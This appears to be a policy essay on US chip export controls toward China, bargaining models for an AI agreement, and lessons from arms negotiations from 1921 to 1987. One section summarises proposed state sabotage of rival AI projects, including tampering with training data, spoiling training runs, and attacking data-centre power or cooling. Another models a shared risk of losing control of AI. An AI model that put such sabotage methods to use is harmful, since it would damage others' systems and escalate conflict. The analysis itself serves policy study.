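Critics of denial like the example of supercomputers best. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying four Chinese institutions, one of which was about to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. A year later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors and was almost three times as fast on the standard test. But its designers had started long before the ban, and a Chinese machine of 2011 already ran on an earlier processor from the same family. TaihuLight was also slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that depends on moving data,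 because its memory was poor. The Tianhe-2 upgrade came about two years late and still relied partly on Intel. In 2021, as Cao and colleagues note, Washington blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputer organisations, including the Shanghai centre behind the Sunway processors.

The American export controls on satellites are an example of controls that other countries did not join. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons, after American companies had helped China investigate rocket failures. By 2005 a European manufacturer had built a satellite designed to avoid the American rules, and a Chinese rocket launched it. The first two satellites of China's own large model failed, one soon after launch in 2006 and the other, which China had sold to Nigeria, in 2008. Later ones worked, and China sold them to several developing countries. American manufacturers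 lost business to Europe over the same period, although a slump in the satellite industry makes it hard to say how much of that loss the rules caused.

India wanted a powerful Cray supercomputer for scientific work, but the US government feared India would use it to design weapons and sold it a weaker model for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a new computing centre in 1988, and by 1991 the centre had built the PARAM 8000 by linking many small processors from the British company Inmos. Without the denial, the programme clearly would not have begun when it did, but the denial did not lead to an independent chip industry, and Indian supercomputers still depend largely on imported processors.

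The Soviet bloc is the main counterexample. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through a committee called CoCom, which left the bloc few other places to buy. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965, and Soviet and East European engineers had their own copies from 1972. East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass-producing them, and never mass-produced its own. Central planning would have held these countries back anyway, so the embargo explains only part of the lag.

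Liu and colleagues mention a case that fits the critics' argument better than any of these. When war cut France off from British cotton yarn under Napoleon, French producers took up mechanised spinning, and the effects lasted. Spinning machines were simple enough for a protected industry to learn to use. Huawei could also develop the phone software it needed after losing access to Google's services in 2019, partly because much of the code it built on was free for anyone to use. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei kept its system compatible with Android apps at first and dropped Android completely only in 2024. Companies trying to build an EUV machine have no similar free base to start from.

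Substitution was quickest where engineers had a head start or could still buy the hardest parts from someone else. Huawei had both advantages when it built the 910C, which used Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. It has since lost much of that foreign supply, so its position is now more like the Soviet bloc's. But China has a far larger market than the Soviet bloc had, its companies compete with one another, and they can still buy many foreign chipmaking tools. China will probably do much better than the Soviet Union did, but advance more slowly than the Sunway example suggests.

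### Whether selling chips would now slow China down

Lifting the controls might not slow Chinese chipmaking, even if imposing them sped it up. Bresnick argues that stricter controls would now do little to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing knows the United States could cut off the supply at any time and will therefore keep funding alternatives. Pausing the controls would not change Beijing's view of that risk.

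Beijing can also reserve customers for Huawei, as it did after Trump approved the H200. While memory is scarce, Huawei cannot fill all its orders, so competition from Nvidia would do little to slow its growth. Nvidia's sales would take more business from Huawei once Huawei's factories had caught up with demand, but by then Beijing would have less need to let Nvidia in.

Rhodium Group also points out that selling China better chips as Chinese chips improve would give Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each Huawei advance would oblige Washington to offer something better.

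## When a lead improves bargaining terms in theory

Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly but from a small base, so the United States will probably keep a large compute advantage for several years. Whether that advantage gets the United States a better deal with China depends on what each government expects to happen if there is no deal, which bargaining theorists call its outside option.

### Dividing the gains from a deal

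In the simplest model, an agreement on AI gives the United States and China 100 points to divide. Each country gets its outside option, meaning what it would expect without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds. Suppose each expects 30 points from racing. An agreement then adds 40, so each gets 30 + 20 = 50. If denying China computing power raises the American outside option to 45 and lowers the Chinese one to 15, an agreement still adds 40, but the United States gets 65 and China gets 35.

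In general, if the outside options are *L* for the leader and *R* for the rival, the leader gets 50 + (*L* − *R*)/2. Because only the difference matters, denial can improve American terms even when Chinese retaliation leaves both countries with worse outside options, as long as China's falls further.

| Situation | United States without a deal | China without a deal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 30 | 30 | 50 to 50 |
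| Denial | 45 | 15 | 65 to 35 |
| Denial with severe retaliation | 25 | 15 | 55 to 45 |
| The United States expects to win the race | 80 | 25 | No deal |

In the last row, the two countries together expect 105 points from racing, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. China could offer at most 75 without being worse off than in a race, and the United States would refuse because it expects 80 from racing. A lead can therefore be too large for the two sides to reach a deal. U.S. officials who cannot say how large a lead would be enough may already be close to that position.

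*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows why such a deadlock should be unusual. If a country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake, then both sides would do better with any settlement that gives that country between 50% and 70% of the stakes. The same reasoning applies to an AI race that is wasteful or dangerous. The two sides' expectations can be accurate and still add up to more than 100 if racing would produce more than a deal, for example because a pause would delay new medicines. Otherwise, at least one side is too optimistic.

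Talking may not correct the optimism, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how good the Japanese army had become. Fearon argues that the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and that Japan could have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it. An American company with a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position, because a demonstration that convinced Chinese experts might also help them copy the model.

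### When the rival expects to catch up

The model so far leaves out the future. Suppose China expects to catch up in a year and then get an even split. If it values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 points, minus any losses China suffers while it waits. China should refuse an offer of 35 points today unless those losses are more than 10 points.

| Years until China expects parity | Value of waiting, if the wait is free | Value of waiting, if it costs 3 points a year |
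|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 42 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 32.8 | 20.8 |

If China loses nothing by waiting, it should hold out for parity that is three years away. If it loses 3 points for each year it waits, it should hold out only if parity is no more than a year away. Denying China computing power can strengthen the American position by pushing back the expected date of parity or by increasing what China loses each year until then.

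A lead gives very little bargaining advantage if both sides expect it to vanish within a year. China's outside option then rises from 15 to 42, which is what it can get by waiting. If the United States loses nothing by waiting, its own outside option is 45, and the deal gives it 51.5 and China 48.5. The United States would get more if it could use its year in the lead well. Forecasts that Chinese chipmaking will stay far behind until 2030 help American negotiators only if Beijing believes them.

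### When the lead keeps growing

A rival that expects to fall further behind has the opposite incentive, to settle quickly. Suppose the outside options are 45 for the United States and 15 for China this year, but will be 60 and 10 next year. The split would be 65 to 35 now and 75 to 25 in a year. China would sign for a permanent 35, but nothing would stop the United States from reopening the agreement next year and offering 25. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once the balance of power has changed. Salib and Goldstein think Beijing will insist that a deal not leave China permanently second, and the commitment problem makes that condition harder to meet.

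A growing lead does not always prevent a deal. Even if China expects only 25 next year, that is worth 22.5 now, which is still better than 15. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how fast power has to shift before bargaining must fail. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the leader and the rival can each secure now without a deal, *M*₁′ what the leader will be able to secure next period, *T* the total, and δ the value today of a point next period. Bargaining breaks down if

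δ*M*₁′ − *M*₁ > *T* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what an agreement adds. With outside options of 45 and 15 and δ at 0.9, the American outside option would have to jump from 45 to about 95 in a single year. Extending the American lead from seven months to twelve would probably not cause such a jump, but AI systems that suddenly began to build much better successors might.

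The condition is simpler if the rival's alternative is war. Suppose fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. The rival then prefers to fight now if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If fighting destroys 5% of what is at stake, an expected rise of just over 5 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20%, the rise must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no rise is large enough.

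Fearon points out that a declining country may go to war even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would not have been credible because Russia would have little reason to keep it once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this commitment problem made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems.

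China is the declining power if the controls work, but the United States is if Chinese chipmakers catch up. In the second case, denying China computing power is a mild form of preventive action against a rising rival.

Fearon's remedy is for the country gaining strength to give up some of it. In the historical European balance of power, states that won territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A United States with a fast-growing lead could similarly sell China chips or cap its own compute, which is the opposite of what supporters of denial recommend.

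But chips are a source of power, so a concession now may lead to larger demands later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell, building on later work by Fearon, finds that such concessions need not end in war if each one shifts power only slightly, but they can if a single concession shifts it a lot. Trading a few thousand chips at a time would therefore be fairly safe. Trading machines that let China make its own advanced chips would be much riskier, because the United States could not undo their effect by stopping the next shipment.

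### Sabotage and preventive attack

Open war between nuclear powers would destroy so much that even a large shift in AI capability might not justify it. Sabotage would do far less damage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it already limits how far any country can get ahead. For much the same reasons as Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state to disable a rival's project before it produces superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

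Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks that get steadily more severe. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders could then tamper with training data or chip factories, and hackers could quietly spoil a training run, which often goes wrong anyway. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and eventually use missiles. They doubt that a country could protect itself by building data centres underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

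If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, denial cannot give the United States an outside option of 80. If China has a 40% chance of wrecking the American project, and a wrecked project is worth nothing, the American outside option falls to 48. A deal becomes possible again, with a split of 61.5 to 38.5. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. The country that is behind can make that threat too, so it has bargaining power that doesn't show up in a comparison of chips or models.

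*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could be useful, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close. But it argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and could escalate into military conflict. If developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

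There is also no obvious point at which to attack. A country can see a missile launch, but an AI lead grows month by month, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving ordinary customers. Powell's condition for war also fits sabotage only loosely, because in his model the winner settles the dispute permanently, whereas a sabotaged company can start again.

Chip factories are another possible target. Almost all of America's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. If China also received many chips from there, stopping production would hurt both countries' AI. The more of these chips America denies China, the less a stoppage would hurt China's AI compared with America's. China also has many other reasons to attack Taiwan or leave it alone.

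### Making an offer to lift controls believable

Offering to lift the controls is a safer way to use them. Suppose China would gain 20 points if the controls were permanently lifted, and lose 12 by making the concession Washington wants. Beijing should accept only if it thinks Washington is more than 60% likely to keep its promise.

Washington's negotiators need the authority to lift the controls. The administration can now ease most of them by changing its licensing policy, though a bar on Blackwell-class chips would limit that freedom. But a president who can lift controls alone can also restore them, and so can the next president. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe how Trump in 2018 left the Iran nuclear agreement made under his predecessor and restored sanctions that also applied to foreign companies. A law to carry out a chip agreement would be harder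 to pass than a policy change but also harder to reverse, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

The United States must also be able to restore the controls if China cheats. This works badly with ordinary chips, because those already delivered keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from the supplier. Other features could estimate a chip's location by timing signals from known places, or limit how many chips can work together. These features are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but they would also turn a sale to China into something closer to a lease.

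China would then be building its AI industry on machines that a foreign government could switch off. Chinese officials have already objected to the possibility of Nvidia tracking its chips. An offer to lift the controls is worth less to Beijing the more easily Washington can restore them. The United States could instead deliver ordinary chips, without a remote off switch, in small batches that are each conditional on compliance. That would still limit what it could lose at any stage.

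Verification would help both sides. The United States would learn whether China was keeping its promise, and China would have some protection against an American president who invented a breach as an excuse. Hendrycks and colleagues propose cameras that show signs of tampering. They also propose AI inspectors, which they admit are speculative, to examine a data centre's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model. They reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could yet verify one, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

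### Why adversaries concede little

Even a believable offer may win less from a rival than from a friend. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that countries are eager to use economic pressure against adversaries but get the largest concessions from allies. A government that expects many future disputes with the country pressing it worries that giving in now will weaken it in all of them, while one that expects few can weigh the concession against the cost of the sanctions.

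Drezner begins with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, but it gave up no territory until armies forced it out. At about the same time, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused and lost the next election, and its successor agreed. The demands were very different, so the cases prove little by themselves, but they illustrate the argument well.

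In the bargaining model, a deal gives China 35 points and refusing gives it 15. If Beijing thinks signing would lose it 22 points in later disputes, the deal is worth only 13, and it should refuse. The size of that loss depends on what Washington asks for. A public retreat over Taiwan would weaken Beijing's later position a great deal, while a joint limit on dangerous AI experiments might weaken it very little.

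Drezner expects even adversaries to make moderate concessions when sanctions hurt them much more than the country imposing them, and minor ones when the difference is small. A wide compute gap might therefore bring some concessions from China, provided that China could not do comparable damage by restricting rare earth exports.

He also defines economic coercion as a threat to disrupt trade unless the target meets a stated political demand. The 2022 chip controls were not coercion by this definition, because Washington did not say what China could do to get them lifted. To use the controls as leverage, Washington would have to say what it wanted in return.

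Theories of this kind have a mixed record. Morgan and Kobayashi tested several predictions from a game-theoretic model of sanctions and found no support for them. The governments in their data seemed to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the model assumed. This is a good reason not to treat the point totals here as forecasts.

### Dependence and chokepoints

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade creates power. When one of two trading countries depends on the trade much more than the other, the less dependent country can threaten to interrupt it. Nazi Germany deliberately built up such dependence among its eastern neighbours in the 1930s. Hirschman later re-examined his argument critically in *Beyond asymmetry*. The 1945 book also describes a "supply effect" in which, as a column on interest.co.nz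 explains, countries become harder to pressure by using trade to stockpile what they need and shift their business towards reliable partners. China's purchases of foreign memory and chipmaking tools before restrictions took effect fit this description.

Hirschman's theory favours supplying China with computing power over denying it, but Farrell and Newman explain how a government can have leverage without selling much itself. Worldwide networks tend to grow around a few hubs that are cheapest for everyone to use. A government with authority over a hub can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the resulting leverage as a bargaining advantage that comes from a country's position in a network.

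Advanced chipmaking has unusually clear hubs, most notably ASML and TSMC. But Farrell and Newman add two conditions that limit American power over them. The government needs legal authority over the hub, and countries that share that authority have to act together. It also needs domestic institutions capable of using the hub. The United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic, for instance, but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. In chips it has the institutions but needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so it cannot offer Beijing everything on its own authority, and could not promise an EUV machine, for example, unless the Netherlands agreed.

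Denying a rival access to a hub can also make the rival harder to monitor. If Chinese companies moved from rented data centres abroad to ones in Inner Mongolia using Huawei's chips, Washington would lose a chance to monitor them that could have helped it verify an agreement. Countries also look for alternatives to a hub that has been, or might be, used against them. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by working on wireless. A threat to cut off access therefore tends to weaken over time, and it weakens faster when the hub is easier to replace. Chipmaking hubs are very hard to replace, so the threat should weaken slowly.

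### A danger that both sides share

The calculations so far assume that the winner of the race stays in control of the AI. Suppose instead that racing carries a risk *r* that people lose control, which leaves both countries with nothing, and that an agreement would remove this risk. Each country's outside option is then multiplied by 1 − *r*. If the outside options would be 80 and 25 without the risk, a deal becomes possible once both countries put the risk above about 5%.

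| Risk of losing control in a race | United States without a deal | China without a deal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 25 | No deal |
| 10% | 72 | 22.5 | 75 to 25 |
| 20% | 64 | 20 | 72 to 28 |
| 50% | 40 | 12.5 | 64 to 36 |

The risk of disaster lowers the leader's outside option more than the rival's, because the leader has more to lose. As that risk rises, the terms become more equal and denial improves the leader's terms less. If denial moves the outside options from 30 each to 45 for the United States and 15 for its rival, the United States gains 15 points when racing is safe, but only 7.5 when there is an even chance of disaster.

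Whether a deal is possible depends on the risk each government believes in. If China thought the race was perfectly safe, a deal would be possible once the United States put the risk above 6.25%, but if the United States thought it was safe, China would have to put the risk above 20%. In this example, evidence of danger does more to bring about a deal when it persuades the country ahead. The KU Leuven model emphasised the fears of the country behind, but in that model the country ahead had already paused.

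A leader may also knowingly accept a large risk. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The model lends their fear some support, because a government that expected 80 points from winning safely and had been offered 65 would do better to race at any risk below about 19%.

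## What past technological leads achieved in arms negotiations

In theory, a technological lead brings better terms if the rival expects the lead to last and trusts the leader to keep a deal. Four arms negotiations between 1921 and 1987 allow a rough test of this, because historians can now read much of what officials on both sides wrote at the time.

| Negotiation | The lead | The offer | The rival's prospect of catching up | Outcome |
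|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22 | The United States could outbuild any other navy | Stop building and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at 10:10:6 | Poor, as Japan's navy minister knew | Treaty, in force until the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the United States had atomic bombs | Give up the bombs once international control was working | Good, with help from spies | No agreement; first Soviet test in 1949 |
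| SALT, 1969–72 | The United States was about five years ahead in multiple-warhead missiles | Ban them, with inspections on Soviet soil | Good | No limit; both sides deployed thousands of warheads |
| INF talks, 1981–87 | The Soviet Union led until American missiles arrived in 1983 | Both sides give up the whole class of missile | Moscow had no equivalent missile so close to the United States | Treaty; the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |

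### Trading unfinished battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships for each country to scrap. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), printed by the Senate, contains his speech and the proposal, under which the United States would give up 30 ships, half of them unfinished. A naval officer's assessment, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), describes the plan as destroying over half the tonnage that the three navies had built or were building, then holding the fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6 for ten years.

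That ratio was much better for the United States than its existing fleet justified. Japan calculated existing British, American and Japanese strengths at 147:100:70.5, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Hughes's plan lowered Britain's strength from 147% of America's to 100%, and Japan's from 70.5% to 60%. Hughes got these terms mainly by offering not to finish ships.

His threat to finish them was weaker than it looked, because American voters disliked military spending and Congress might well have refused to pay for the whole programme. But Britain was deep in debt and could not count on Congress refusing.

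Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, saw no hope of Japan catching up. In a message he dictated in Washington, he reasoned that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing money, and that only the United States could lend enough. His naval adviser thought 60% was too little to defend Japan and held out for 70%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to the delegation, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept 60% if he refused to compromise.

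Japan still got a concession in return. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Kato asked the United States and Britain to limit the defences of their forward bases in the western Pacific. Hughes agreed because he did not expect Congress to fund bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Without them, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so Japan was left dominant in its own region even though it had the smallest of the three fleets.

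The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty stopped the race in battleships, but the navies soon began to compete in cruisers, whose number it did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after its naval leaders had spent years complaining about the inferior ratio the treaty assigned it. The American advantage in shipbuilding had secured about 15 years of restraint on the largest ships, a substantial but temporary result.

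### The atomic monopoly

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control atomic energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would eliminate its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other country could build a bomb. Countries that broke the rules would face automatic punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

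Moscow objected to the order of the steps, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet delegation wanted to abolish the bombs first and set up the authority afterwards. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it also complained that negotiations could not be fair while Washington could use its monopoly to coerce others into accepting the plan. Neither side could guarantee that the other would complete its half of the bargain.

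The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which publishes Soviet documents from the negotiations, dates Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. It adds that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Truman had told Baruch that the United States should keep its weapons until it was sure nobody else could arm.

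The United States expected a long lead in atomic weapons and tried to use it against the Soviet Union, which expected the lead to be short. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. It needed four, partly because its spies had supplied details of the American design.

Timing was not the only obstacle, though. Stalin was unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around the Soviet Union on any schedule, and a longer American monopoly might only have made him work harder on a Soviet bomb. The episode does show that even a very large lead is not enough by itself to win concessions. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, yet the Soviets made no concession on the bomb.

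### Multiple warheads and bargaining chips

By the late 1960s both superpowers had large missile forces. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* puts the American total at 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based missiles, unchanged since 1967. Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks. The United States was ahead in MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. It began deploying them in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any.

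Washington offered to ban MIRVs if inspectors could check Soviet missile sites, a condition the White House had good reason to think Moscow would reject. Moscow offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it keep learning how to make them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Henry Kissinger joking that it was clever to propose banning something only the other side had. The SALT agreements of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs.

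The historian Stephan Kieninger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, to restore American superiority. He calls the result self-defeating because they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. Soviet missiles were bigger, so each could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered the technology. The Pentagon's official history, by the OSD Historical Office, says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Aiming two warheads at each of 1,054 silos would take 2,108 single-warhead missiles, but only 211 missiles with ten warheads each.

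Kissinger then tried to trade, asking at one meeting whether the United States could let Moscow have more launchers in return for an American advantage in MIRVed launchers. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, dismissed the idea because American missiles lacked the accuracy and carrying capacity to make such a lead worth having. In 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world full of MIRVs would mean.

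Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban that actually stopped its own programme. But the United States never seriously offered a test ban without inspections, even though it could have monitored flight tests from a distance. Domestic politics was also an obstacle. According to the chapter *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* in the biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details and wanted an agreement before the 1972 election.

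SALT also popularised the bargaining chip, a weapon that a government builds partly to trade it away. The Nixon administration defended its anti-missile system as a bargaining chip when Congress was reluctant to pay for it. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, both countries agreed to keep only two small anti-missile sites each. Kissinger's office expected critics to call the remaining American system useless and to complain that the treaty had done nothing about Soviet offensive missiles (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972). Those complaints are fair, but the American system did help secure limits on Soviet anti-missile defences, and many senators were glad to give it up.

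Weapons are harder to give up when a country's own armed forces value them. Kissinger backed the long-range cruise missile in 1973 partly to bargain it away in the next round of talks, but then found that the Pentagon wanted to keep it. MIRVs also became part of the American war plan as soon as the armed forces had them. A government that builds a lead as a bargaining chip therefore risks its own officials deciding that the lead is worth more than any deal.

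### What moved Moscow in 1987

The INF Treaty is the favorite example of those who support negotiating from strength. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to negotiate and, if that failed, to deploy American missiles in Europe. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles, and Moscow refused. American cruise missiles and Pershing IIs arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. They returned in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty on roughly the terms that Moscow had rejected six years earlier. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

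According to Kieninger, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought the deployment had to come first because Moscow would not otherwise have reduced its SS-20s. Gorbachev's recollection partly supports Shultz's view. He told Lifflander (2012), in *Q&A*, that having Pershings five minutes from Moscow was "like holding a gun to our head", and that he regretted the Soviet decision to deploy the SS-20s.

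Other historians give the missiles less credit. Brookings (2016) points to Gorbachev's doubts about spending so much on the military when the economy was in such trouble. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, thinks the missiles would have stayed if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show how much the treaty depended on the Soviets' new willingness to accept intrusive verification, which had seemed an insurmountable obstacle.

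The order of events suggests that the missiles do not fully explain the treaty. For more than a year after they arrived, Gorbachev's predecessors responded only by walking out of the talks. The treaty came once Moscow had a leader who wanted one. Gorbachev also announced large cuts in Soviet troops in 1988 without getting any American cuts in exchange, so he did not have to be forced to disarm. But the missiles did make a deal easier for him to defend at home. In exchange for destroying the SS-20s he got the Pershings removed, which he could justify to his generals far more easily than a one-sided withdrawal.

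The treaty is also an odd example of what a lead can do, because the United States had no lead in this class of missile. It started behind, roughly caught up, and then offered to give up all of these missiles. Moscow did fear falling behind in the technology of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences in space, but Reagan would not trade it. The State Department's history, *Milestones*, records that Soviet demands to give up the programme stalled the talks. They progressed again in 1987 after Moscow dropped the condition. Fear of the programme may have made Gorbachev keener to negotiate, but Washington's refusal to bargain over this lead delayed the agreement while the two issues were linked.

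### Counting the outcomes of nuclear crises

Four cases are too few to show much. Political scientists have studied larger sets of cases, though of crises and threats rather than treaties, to see whether a stronger arsenal gets a country what it wants.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that nuclear superiority helps a state win crises. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. For example, each side might gain 10 points from winning, while in a war the stronger side would lose 50 and the weaker side 100. If standing firm wins unless war breaks out, the stronger side should accept a risk of war of up to about 17%, and the weaker side only about 9%, so the weaker side should back down first. Kroenig tested this on 20 crises from a widely used database. He split them into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair twice, once from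 each side, which made 52 observations. States with more warheads than their opponent won 54% of the time, and states with fewer won 15%.

*Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 "compellent" threats, which demand that the other side change its behaviour or give something up. Nuclear states succeeded with 20% of their threats and other states with more than 30%. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons or nuclear superiority helped. They argue that targets don't believe nuclear threats because carrying one out would harm the threatening state far more than the usual prize is worth.

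Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as success. Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory, presumably because China did not attack, although the United States was defending the status quo and asked China to give up nothing. He also counts the Congo crisis of 1964, in which American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages and Moscow only objected. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that counting every pair of countries twice makes 20 crises look like much more evidence than they are. Kroenig's method also treats allies as separate opponents, so it records the Soviet success over the Berlin Wall in 1961 both as a defeat for the stronger United States and as a stronger power's victory over Britain and France. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted American weapons as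 protecting those allies, the advantage of superiority disappeared.

Kroenig replied that their data must be faulty, because conventional military strength did not help either, and in some versions weaker states did better. But these results are less surprising given that powerful states often make large demands, and that a weak state that gives in once may face another demand later.

Sechser and Fuhrmann are too hard on him when they say that superiority is no better than a coin flip because the stronger side won 10 of his 20 crises. Their own table shows that the weaker side won only 2 and that the other 8 had no winner. Even without Taiwan and the Congo, the stronger side won 8 of the 10 crises that had a winner. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in 18, so there may be a real association, but it rests on very few events.

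Later work mostly weakens the case for superiority. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, David Logan re-ran Kroenig's models with other measures of nuclear strength and found that superiority was not a significant factor. Logan (2022) adds in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* that American and Soviet leaders judged the balance subjectively and inconsistently, so warhead counts may not capture what they believed. Sukin (2023) finds in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* that the link between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between arsenals grows. A state that enters a crisis against a far stronger opponent usually cares a great deal about the outcome and will take bigger risks.

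Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps overlook this kind of selection. Governments know roughly how strong they are and avoid confrontations they expect to lose, so the crises that happen tend to be evenly matched, and strength no longer predicts the winner. Superiority could then matter a lot without showing up in the statistics, because it affects what governments do before any crisis starts. Downes and Glaser expect its effect to be visible only when a threat surprises the target, as with Japan in 1945.

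### What separated the treaties from the failures

Japan accepted a lower ratio because it expected to do worse in an open race. Stalin in 1946 and Soviet leaders in 1970 expected to have the weapon they lacked within a few years, and kept working on it. These cases fit the bargaining theory well. The INF case fits less well, because Gorbachev's priorities changed more than the military balance did.

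The successful offers also required the leading country to give something up immediately. Hughes offered to scrap 15 unfinished ships in his opening speech, and Reagan offered to remove every missile he had deployed. By contrast, Baruch offered to disarm at the end of a process that the United States would largely control, and in 1970 the White House was not sure it wanted its offer accepted.

Verification also mattered, though perhaps less than the importance of the weapon. Anyone could count battleships in a harbour, and by 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to let Americans watch it destroy missiles, which it had not been in 1946 or 1970. With only two successes and two failures, and all these differences occurring together, nobody can tell which was decisive.

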